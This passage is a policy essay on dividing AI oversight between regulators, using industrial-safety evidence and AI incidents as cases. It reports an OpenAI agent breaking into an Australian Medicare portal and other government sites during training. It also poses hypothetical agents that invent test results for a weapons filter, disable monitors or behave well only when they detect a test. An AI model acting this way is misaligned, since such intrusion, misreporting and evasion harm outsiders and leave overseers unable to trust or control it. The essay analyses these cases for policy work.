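Andrew Hale, a safety researcher whose work Wright discusses, accepted only a narrower version of the hypothesis, that near misses share causes with disasters when they could have become disasters. At a Dutch chemical plant, Hale found that almost all injuries that kept people off work happened during activities such as walking or using the stairs. A manager could learn little from those injuries about the risk of a chemical release.

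*Preventing Serious Injuries & Fatalities*, an article from the American Society of Safety Professionals, supports the narrower version. Researchers examined incident reports from seven multinational companies and judged whether each incident could realistically cause a death or a life-changing injury if it happened again. On average, 21% met that standard, with a range from 10% to 36% across companies. A back strain from lifting a box would rarely meet it, but a fall from a height would. A foot broken by stepping on a rock can look the same in an injury log as one broken by a forklift running over it.

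The researchers also compared the causes of 55 incidents that had the potential to cause serious harm with those of 35 that did not. Failures in programmes to prevent deaths, such as rules for working at height, explained 42% of the first group and none of the second. This difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers probably used similar facts to identify causes and to judge whether an incident was potentially fatal. They also left out explosions and accidents with several deaths. But the classification explains how a company could cut its injuries sharply without preventing many deaths. In the United States, the rate of non-fatal injuries fell by 34% over the decade the article covers, while the death rate fell by only 12.5%.

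Counts of minor incidents can still be useful sometimes. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, followed more than 25,000 American mines from 2000 to 2012. A mine with more low-severity incidents in one year was more likely to have a death in the next. The link was stronger for more severe incidents, consistent with the triangle, but this pattern depended on how the researchers divided injuries into levels. *Heinrich Revisited* (2020) again found that minor incidents could predict deaths the following year, with important caveats.

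The difference may be partly because American mines must report roof falls, unplanned explosions and failures of hoisting equipment even when nobody gets hurt. These events are much closer to the causes of mining deaths than cuts and sprains are. The association doesn't show that preventing minor incidents would prevent deaths, since a badly run mine could have more of both.

### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, an explosion and fire at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. At the urging of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former U.S. Secretary of State. *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (2007) distinguishes two kinds of safety. Personal safety covers accidents such as slips and vehicle crashes, which usually hurt one worker. Process safety covers leaks, excessive pressure,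 corrosion and other faults that can lead to a fire or explosion.

BP had emphasised personal safety and greatly improved its injury figures. The panel found that the company had mistaken this for a sign that its process safety was acceptable, but all five of its American refineries had tolerated serious departures from safe practice. BP's management system also failed to ensure timely inspections of equipment, checks on critical alarms and investigations of near misses. Managers could have looked for warnings of an explosion in these areas.

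The panel assessed BP's safety management in general and did not investigate the cause of the Texas City explosion. Its findings are therefore strong evidence that BP misread its injury figures, but they do not show that better figures would have prevented the disaster. Two fatal incidents at the refinery in 2004 were also warnings. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board later told BP to improve its incident reporting and use new indicators of safety.

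### How to read a small incident

An injury count can mislead because it ignores how likely each type of incident is to become a disaster. If a refinery has nₖ incidents of type k in a year, and each has a probability pₖ of becoming a disaster, the expected number of disasters is the sum of nₖ × pₖ over all types. The usual count is the sum of nₖ alone. Suppose the refinery has 200 slips a year, which can't cause an explosion, and 10 gas leaks, each with a 1 in 500 chance of causing one. A safety campaign then halves the slips, while neglected maintenance doubles the leaks. The count falls from 210 to 120, but the expected number of explosions doubles from 0.02 to 0.04 a year.

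Small incidents generally help predict a large one when they share a causal path with it, but counting incidents alone is misleading. For an AI model, that path includes its tendencies, its abilities, its access to tools and the safeguards around it. An agent that switches off a monitor to finish a routine coding task has taken a step that an agent escaping control would also need to take. Bias in a hiring tool follows a different path, so fewer complaints about it are not evidence that a frontier model has become safer.

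Bayes' rule shows how much a single incident should change someone's mind. Suppose 5% of models have a lasting tendency to evade oversight, and 60% of those would disable a monitor at some point in ordinary work, compared with 10% of other models. Seeing a model disable a monitor multiplies the odds that it has the tendency by 6, from 1:19 to 6:19, which raises the probability from 5% to 24%. Now suppose 90% of models with the tendency flatter users, and so do 85% of the others. Seeing flattery raises the probability only to 5.3%. These numbers are invented. Researchers need to estimate how much more common each failure is among models with the tendency, and one way is to run experiments on whether one failure leads to another.

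The rule also means that an investigator needs to know more than how much damage an incident did. A reporting duty that begins only after injury or a material increase in catastrophic risk will miss many incidents that did no harm but developed in a way that could lead to serious harm. Most of the reporting duties in California's frontier AI law have this limit.

### Where AI differs

Millions of copies of an AI model share the same weights, so one well-documented failure is evidence about all of them. This gives investigators an advantage they don't have with railway drivers, whose habits differ. Large-scale use can also reveal faults too rare for tests to catch. If a model passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 (the standard 95% limit). At that rate, 50 million tasks a day would produce about 15,000 failures.

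The same uniformity makes some failures more dangerous. If two people check a design independently and each misses 1% of faults, only 1 fault in 10,000 will get past both. If the checkers are two copies of one model with the same blind spot, nearly 1 in 100 may get past both. A flaw that has caused only a few scattered complaints can then cause failures in many places at once, without the long series of minor accidents that a factory might have had first.

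Incident records also go out of date faster for AI models than for mines. Yorio and Moore used one year's incidents to predict deaths in the next, and a mine changes fairly little in that time. A single update made GPT-4o much more flattering, so a good record from the old version would have been poor evidence about the new one. An incident report is therefore of limited use unless it identifies the model's version, instructions and safeguards. An update can also make a familiar fault more dangerous by giving the model greater ability or access, which would raise p in the refinery calculation while n stayed the same.

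People hide failures too. Wright had to discard 26 of 116 investigations of trains passing red signals because they contained too little information. Drivers had a reason to say little, since they would be taken off driving duties after a third such incident. But the signal system usually recorded that the train had passed the signal, whatever the driver said. By contrast, a model that behaves well when it detects signs of a test may produce no incident to record during testing.

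Unlike railway investigators, AI investigators can restart an agent from the moment before an incident and change one condition at a time. For example, they could have the same agent audit a billing system and then the safeguards on a dangerous model, with equally long files and the same planted faults. If it falsely reported a complete review about equally often in both, complaints from billing departments would be a useful warning that safeguard audits might be incomplete too. If it did so in 40% of billing audits and 2% of safeguard audits, those complaints would be a much poorer guide. The investigators would still need logs from real work, because the agent might have recognised the safeguard audit as a test.

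## How should oversight be divided?

To learn whether false billing audits are a warning of false safeguard audits, an investigator needs records of both. Under divided oversight, a consumer agency might have complaints about the billing audits, while a frontier regulator has only the developer's reports on the safeguards. Three cases show what each authority would see under current or proposed rules: an update that makes a popular chatbot flatter its users, an agent that falsifies results inside its developer's own research, and the breach of an Australian Medicare portal by an OpenAI agent in June 2026.

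### A flattering update

Suppose a company gives hundreds of millions of people a chatbot as sycophantic as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. Users would notice first, and the company would see the change in their complaints and its own logs. State attorneys general would hear about it if enough people complained or a family sued over a death. But no American frontier AI law in force treats sycophancy as a critical safety incident, so the officials who receive reports under those laws would probably learn of it from the news.

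European officials have a better chance of getting a direct report. Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a model with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office, and a single death or case of serious harm to someone's health can count as one. The developer still has to know about the death and connect it to the chatbot. If people lost only money or friendships because of the update, the developer would probably not have to report it.

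An attorney general or the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer-protection agency, can ask a court to stop an unfair or deceptive practice. The AI Office can require a developer to change or withdraw a model with systemic risk. OpenAI took about five days to withdraw its update, and none of these authorities is likely to act that quickly, so their powers matter most when a company refuses to fix the problem itself.

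Evidence about the cause of a harm might not reach every authority that needs it. An attorney general's lawsuit might reveal that a company had rewarded its model for thumbs-up ratings. A frontier regulator would want to know that, because those rewards might also have made the model more willing to cheat or deceive. But the frontier laws don't require the attorney general to pass the information on, and a court order protecting trade secrets might prevent it.

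### False results in a developer's own research

Suppose a company asks an agent to test whether a new filter catches requests for help with weapons. The agent runs 60 of the 100 planned tests, invents the other 40 results, and reports that the filter works. Nobody outside the company has used the filter, so outsiders can't complain. The company finds out only if someone compares the report with the log.

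A developer whose AI agent invents a result might not have to tell anyone. California's SB 53 requires a report about deception only if the model subverts its developer's controls or monitoring in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. An invented result about a weapons filter might qualify, but one in a study of image captions would not, even if the model's tendency to invent results were the same in both cases. The law also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. A summary could mention that agents falsify results if the company had looked for this.

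An employee might report the case instead. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, points out in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the federal draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would protect only whistleblowers who report a violation of federal law. An agent's false results may not violate any such law. Bullock prefers a separate bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would also protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety. SB 53 similarly protects people who report catastrophic dangers, but mainly employees whose job is to manage the risk of critical safety incidents.

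Outside auditors could examine the logs directly. Illinois will require audits of frontier developers, but Bullock doubts that the state can make those audits rigorous. The state's law calls for auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" but gives no agency explicit power to define those standards for AI, and each company hires and pays its own auditor. Auditors would therefore have a reason to compete by being lenient. A federal agency with the power to license auditors and set rules on conflicts of interest could do better.

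Even a good auditor might not be able to get the problem fixed. Under the June draft, the federal agency could penalise a company for failing to hire an auditor or for withholding records, but Bullock finds it unclear whether the agency could penalise a company for ignoring the auditor's advice. So an auditor might discover the 40 invented results, but nobody would have clear authority to make the company run the tests. The SAFE AI Act, which would put government evaluators inside AI companies, comes closest to covering this case.

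The company may also sell the same model to software developers, whose customers would then depend on an agent that the company had caught inventing test results. A consumer agency could treat this as a hidden product defect, but it would have no obvious way to find out about it.

### The breach of the Medicare portal

Services Australia is the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and it publishes statistics through an online portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach of that portal from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November.

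Early on 19 June, Australian Eastern time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government agency, and failed. It then broke into the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public data. According to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026), this happened during training, on an internal model without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products.

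OpenAI later explained in an email that the agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. The agent read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records, personal information or passwords, deleted any data, or kept a way back into the system. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) cites Guardian reporting that the agent also accessed three other systems that month.

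OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and its security team had recorded it by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia at an address where the public can report security flaws. Staff saw the email the next afternoon in a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the officials who coordinate national cybersecurity learned of it nine days after the email arrived.

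Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach at the United Nations on 23 September. Days later, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for the access and for how it had responded.

Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, another 29 before it told Services Australia, and another nine before the prime minister's office knew, for a total of up to 92 days. A 72-hour deadline like New York's, applied from 12 August, would have cut the 29 days to three and the total to at most 66. Better handling of the email could have saved about another week. Most of the remaining delay came before OpenAI had recorded anything to report.

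Reporting deadlines have this weakness in other cases too. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation into the Hugging Face attack, who said that OpenAI did not notice the attack until well after the threat had ended and the FBI had learned of it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, describes two more incidents that OpenAI rated "critical" but did not discover or disclose until months later. A regulator that wanted earlier warnings would have to require better monitoring as well as faster reports.

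Victims and outside researchers can supply some of the missing information. Huamani and Burke (2026) report in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* that the research lab Transluce found traces on the open web of agents that appeared to come from OpenAI and had attempted a crude, unsuccessful hack of a Department of Education website. Transluce also found activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce Departments and at websites in five states, but could not clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI. A state that found such an attack in its own logs might therefore not know which company to contact.

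### Which law covered the breach?

SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach, because the law covers loss of control only if it results in death or bodily injury. The June federal draft had no such condition, and the FRONTIER Act, which replaced it in July, doesn't appear to have one either. Under either proposal, American officials would probably have received a report, but Australia would still have depended on them or OpenAI to pass it on.

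Australia had no AI-specific law to apply. The Guardian reported that OpenAI would not face criminal penalties, according to Bot Mutiny. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese did not directly answer when asked whether the company had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law. Hacking offences usually depend on what a person knew or intended, and nobody had told the agent to break in. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

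The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led a rapid review of the incident. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* attribute the breach to "mis-aligned activity" by a non-public model and cover reporting duties, the roles of government agencies, and whether existing offences are adequate. The government accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November but has not published the full report.

Australia's AI review recommends that the government consider mandatory, time-bound reports of misaligned behaviour. It also recommends exploring a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a company's model does harm that the company didn't take reasonable steps to prevent. The government also plans a dedicated regulator that could impose significant penalties. But the published review creates no reporting duty and sets no start date, and the government doesn't intend to introduce its bill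 until 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

The breach is hard to classify by severity. Albanese called its direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The harm was far below any catastrophic threshold, yet an agent that breaks into a government server without human direction has taken a step that a much worse cyberattack would also need. A reporting rule based on misaligned behaviour would cover the breach, but one based on damage would not.

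It fits a division by stage even less well, because the agent harmed an outsider while still in development. If the agent had broken into a state government's server, that state could have used its general laws on hacking or negligence, but the June draft would probably have barred it from passing a law specifically on how companies contain models in training.

### Would states be left with the symptoms?

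This is part of a wider objection to dividing oversight by stage. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* criticises a March 2026 White House framework that would have barred states from regulating AI development. Many harms from AI products originate in choices that developers made earlier. A state that could not regulate those choices would often have to respond to harms without addressing their cause.

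Just Security also doubts that courts could separate development from deployment. A state might require a company to audit its training data for bias before releasing a model, and a court could classify that rule as regulating either stage. Agents that adjust their own parameters while they work would make the distinction even harder to draw.

The White House framework would have kept states' generally applicable laws, such as those on negligence and defective products. Just Security argues that AI companies cite these laws when they oppose new legislation, then deny in court that the laws apply to them. In lawsuits over suicides, for instance, chatbot developers have argued that a chatbot is a service rather than a product, and that they owe no duty of care to people who use it for therapy. If courts accept those defences, a law that preserves only general remedies would leave injured people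 with less recourse than it appears to.

Bullock applies a similar objection to the June draft, which would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating" model development. Courts might consider a law's effect as well as its wording, as the Supreme Court did when California banned the sale of certain pork. The Court held that federal law displaced the ban because it functioned as an order to slaughterhouses, which states could not regulate. By the same reasoning, a state could not avoid displacement under the draft by writing a rule about training as a rule about selling chatbots.

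Child-safety laws could fall under this test. Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act regulates companies that offer chatbots to the public, but Bullock suggests that some of these companies could realistically comply with such laws only by changing how they train or fine-tune a model. Bullock is not sure that courts would strike these laws down. The greater worry is about laws that states have not yet written but might need by 2029.

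A reply to Bullock, *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, argues that this reading ignores the word "model". The draft defines a model as a set of weights and reserves only the development of those weights for federal regulation. A chatbot is a system built around the weights, and the draft expressly preserves state laws on offering or using such systems, even though the companies that build them would count as developers under many state laws.

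The essay also disputes the Idaho example. A chatbot company can comply with that law through filters, system prompts, account settings, parental controls and human review. Many such companies don't train a model, and under the law a model's developer is not liable when another company's chatbot breaks the rules. On this reading, the draft would displace only a few state laws, such as the frontier laws and parts of California's rules on training data.

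The reply is convincing about the draft's wording and about companies that build on someone else's model, since a law they could meet only by retraining would be useless. It is less convincing about companies that train the models they sell. A filter that reads one message at a time may miss a danger that develops over a long conversation, which is why OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to interpret requests in light of earlier messages. If a state required reliable behaviour in those conversations, whether a company could comply without retraining would depend on how good filters were that year, so the same law could be valid in one year and invalid in another.

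The GPT-4o case also shows what states could do without regulating training. OpenAI's two fixes were a new system prompt and a return to the previous model. Both were decisions about what to offer the public, so a state could have sought either under the draft. But the draft would have left decisions about how to train the next version to the company and the federal government.

### What a division could gain

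The first reason to give the federal government a separate role is to let it build expertise before an emergency. Bullock argues that AI may pose severe national-security risks within ten years, and possibly within two. If so, serious regulation would fall mostly to the federal government, which is responsible for national security and has far more staff and money than any state. An agency needs years to develop the skills for this work.

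Events in June 2026 support this argument. The administration was worried about what Anthropic's Fable 5 model could do, so it used export controls to stop the company from giving foreign nationals access. In practice, this forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public. Whether or not the decision was wise, Bullock points out that officials had to improvise it from powers Congress had designed for other purposes.

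State laws have also proved easy to satisfy on paper. xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a safety framework that Bullock calls barebones, and California has no realistic way to require more detail. The June draft would have let the Commerce Department set minimum standards for these frameworks.

These are good reasons to build a capable federal regulator, but they don't require the states to stop regulating. Bullock supports the federal half of the draft and opposes its preemption of state laws. Having only one regulator also leaves no backup if it neglects the job. In July Bullock noted that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary who would have been in charge, had generally signalled scepticism about AI safety.

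Classified information is a narrower reason to divide oversight. A rigorous test of whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon may involve comparing its answers with secret designs, which federal laboratories can do more easily than a state agency. Testing whether a model flatters users or misreports its own work doesn't require classified information. A federal laboratory could still tell a state that a new version of a model refuses dangerous requests less often than the previous one, without revealing the requests or the answers.

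The national-market argument for federal rules is mainly about cost. The venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argues that Congress should set the rules for developing models while states police harmful uses, partly because small companies can't afford to follow fifty sets of rules. The firm has invested in AI companies including OpenAI and Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots. Lighter regulation could make those investments more valuable, so the firm's estimates of the regulatory burden need independent checking.

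The argument is strongest for rules about training. A company normally trains one set of weights for the whole country, so one state's training rule affects people in every other state, who had no vote on it. Filters, warnings and age checks can differ from state to state, which also makes states better places to experiment with product rules. Researchers can compare two states that require different age checks, but if one state changes how a company trains its only model, everyone gets the new version and there is nothing to compare it with.

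Fifty different state laws are also less of a problem when a company can obey them all by following the strictest. A developer that reports every incident within New York's 72-hour deadline also meets California's 15-day deadline. Bullock describes the transparency rules in California, New York and Illinois as substantially identical. The problem would be greater if one state required what another forbade, such as chatbots discussing ways to make drug use safer. Just Security adds that Congress may regulate AI because it crosses state lines, but that this doesn't explain why states can't regulate it too.

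States have more experience with everyday harm. Their attorneys general already receive complaints and bring cases about faulty products and deceptive marketing, and Just Security counts nearly 100 AI measures across 38 states. The White House framework had no provisions on discrimination in hiring or lending, or on AI in medical care, so removing state authority over those subjects would have left a gap in oversight rather than dividing it between the states and the federal government.

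### Could a broader idea of safety dilute attention?

People who worry most about catastrophe have another reason to keep the subjects apart. In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam used the term "concept creep" to describe how words for harm, such as "trauma" and "bullying", gradually spread to milder cases. The term "AI safety" could spread in the same way. If it covers both an offensive joke and an agent that disables its monitor, a company can report thousands of safety improvements without making a disaster less likely.

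The same thing could happen to a regulator's time. Suppose an agency receives 50,000 complaints a year about chatbots and 50 reports of agents evading oversight, and has enough staff to investigate 10,000 cases. If it chose cases at random, it would investigate about ten of the evasion reports. Public pressure could reduce that number, since voters file the complaints while the reports come from engineers. BP made a related mistake before the Texas City explosion, when its managers took falling injury figures as a sign that the refinery itself was safe.

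But the agency in this example could investigate all 50 reports by reserving 0.5% of its capacity for them. It would need a protected team and budget for this, but it could keep its other duties. If it also counted each kind of incident separately, a fall in offensive jokes wouldn't hide a rise in disabled monitors.

A narrow definition of safety can leave out everyday harms. OpenAI's release checks in 2025 covered frontier risks but missed GPT-4o's flattery. Officials could also neglect discrimination or fraud because a hypothetical catastrophe seems more important.

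A narrow bill can also lose political support. Bullock observes that the June draft would have displaced some popular child-safety laws while offering no child-safety rules in return, and that child-safety advocates were among its opponents. A bill that covered both child safety and catastrophic risk might have had a better chance of creating the specialised frontier regulator that people worried about catastrophe want. The worry about dilution therefore seems a better argument for protecting a specialised team than for limiting what its colleagues may work on.

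### Five designs

Each way of dividing oversight depends on some assumption about the technology:

| Design | What would have to be true | How well the evidence supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Split by severity | Everyday and catastrophic harms mostly have different causes, or officials can tell early which a failure will lead to | Well for biased records and addictive apps, poorly for cheating and deception |
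| Split by stage | Changes to a product can fix the harms it does, and training doesn't harm outsiders | Partly for filters and warnings, but the Medicare breach happened in training |
| Federal floor | One model can meet the strictest state's rules without breaking another's | Well for current reporting rules, uncertain for future rules about training |
| Shared testing and incident data, separate enforcers | A failure in one setting is informative about others, and records are comparable | Fairly well for cheating and deception, poorly so far for flattery |
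| Single agency | Most AI harms come from the same models or need the same expertise to fix | Poorly, since many harms come from data, product design or users |

Dividing oversight by severity gives the rarest and worst risks their own staff, but someone has to classify each incident before anyone understands it. For example, an agent's false report looks like an everyday fault until investigators find that the same agent has been checking the filters meant to block help with weapons. The division works better for harms whose causes are already known to be separate, such as those caused by a poorly chosen cut-off in a hiring tool.

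Unlike the other options, the federal floor settles only whether states may go further than Washington, so it is compatible with either a severity split or shared data. It would also let a state act if the federal government wrongly assumed that a failure was harmless. But a state could also impose a costly rule based on a mistaken theory about what causes flattery, and a company with one national model might have to apply that rule everywhere.

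A single agency could easily share evidence between its teams. The same officials could ask for a chatbot's complaint records and its training records, as the EU's AI Office could for companies that make both the model and the product. But the four model failures plausibly explain only 6% to 24% of the incidents that Li and colleagues counted. An agency for all AI would have to know about lending, medical devices and child development as well as reinforcement learning, and existing authorities understand much of that.

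Shared testing can help even if the failures don't all come from one source, as long as evidence of one failure improves an official's guess about another. Suppose a frontier regulator can thoroughly test 20 of the 100 model versions that companies release in a year, and ten of the 100 have a serious tendency to evade oversight. If the regulator picks versions at random, it will find two of the ten on average. Now suppose customers complain about false work reports from eight of those ten versions and from 18 of the other 90. If the regulator picks its 20 at random from the 26 versions with complaints, it will find about six on average.

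The numbers are invented, and researchers would have to measure the real ones. If complaints about flattery were equally common for dangerous and harmless versions, sharing those complaints would not help the regulator choose. A consumer agency might still benefit from knowing which versions flatter people most. A sensible system could therefore share reports about cheating and deception widely from the start, and test whether sharing other complaints is useful.

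Sharing also has drawbacks. If too many agencies hold the questions in a safety test, the questions may leak into training data, and models may recognise them. Incident records can contain personal conversations or details that would help an attacker. These are reasons to give a small technical body the full records and tests, and to give other authorities the results.

### One cause, several enforcers

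Food safety shows how oversight could be divided. The same strain of salmonella can contaminate chicken and lettuce. In the United States, the Department of Agriculture regulates chicken, and the Food and Drug Administration regulates lettuce. Public laboratories use a shared network called PulseNet to compare the DNA of bacteria from sick people, which can connect cases that no single agency would have connected. The common database is valuable because the cause is shared, but who should inspect the farms still depends on who knows the industry and has the legal power to act.

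The same reasoning applies to a model that lies about its work. If this tendency leads to both false billing audits and false safeguard audits, the officials responsible for each need to know about it, and neither should have to repeat the other's tests. But their remedies differ. An attorney general can seek compensation for customers who paid for audits that never took place, but a court case over refunds is too slow for an emergency. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, though this would do little for customers seeking refunds.

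Enforcement also depends on regulators' incentives and accountability. A federal regulator may have better engineers but become too close to the few companies it supervises. A state attorney general may be more independent but bring cases that attract publicity instead of those that prevent the most harm. We can't tell which of these risks is worse from evidence that two AI failures share a mechanism.

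One reason to keep some investigators separate from enforcers is that a company that expects a fine for everything it discloses has an incentive to write short reports. British train drivers did this when a third missed signal could take them off the job. The Australian review recommends exploring protections for developers who disclose incidents and near misses, similar to existing "limited use" rules, which restrict what the government may do with information that companies give it about cyberattacks.

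Complete protection for companies that report incidents would go too far. OpenAI took 29 days to tell Services Australia about a breach it had already recorded, and no law set a deadline. A mandatory report could cover the model's version, the task, the tools and safeguards in place, what the model did, and who might be affected. Further details about the cause, along with reports of near misses, could go to investigators who may share their technical findings but may not use the company's account to punish it. An enforcer who wanted to bring a case would have to obtain the evidence separately.
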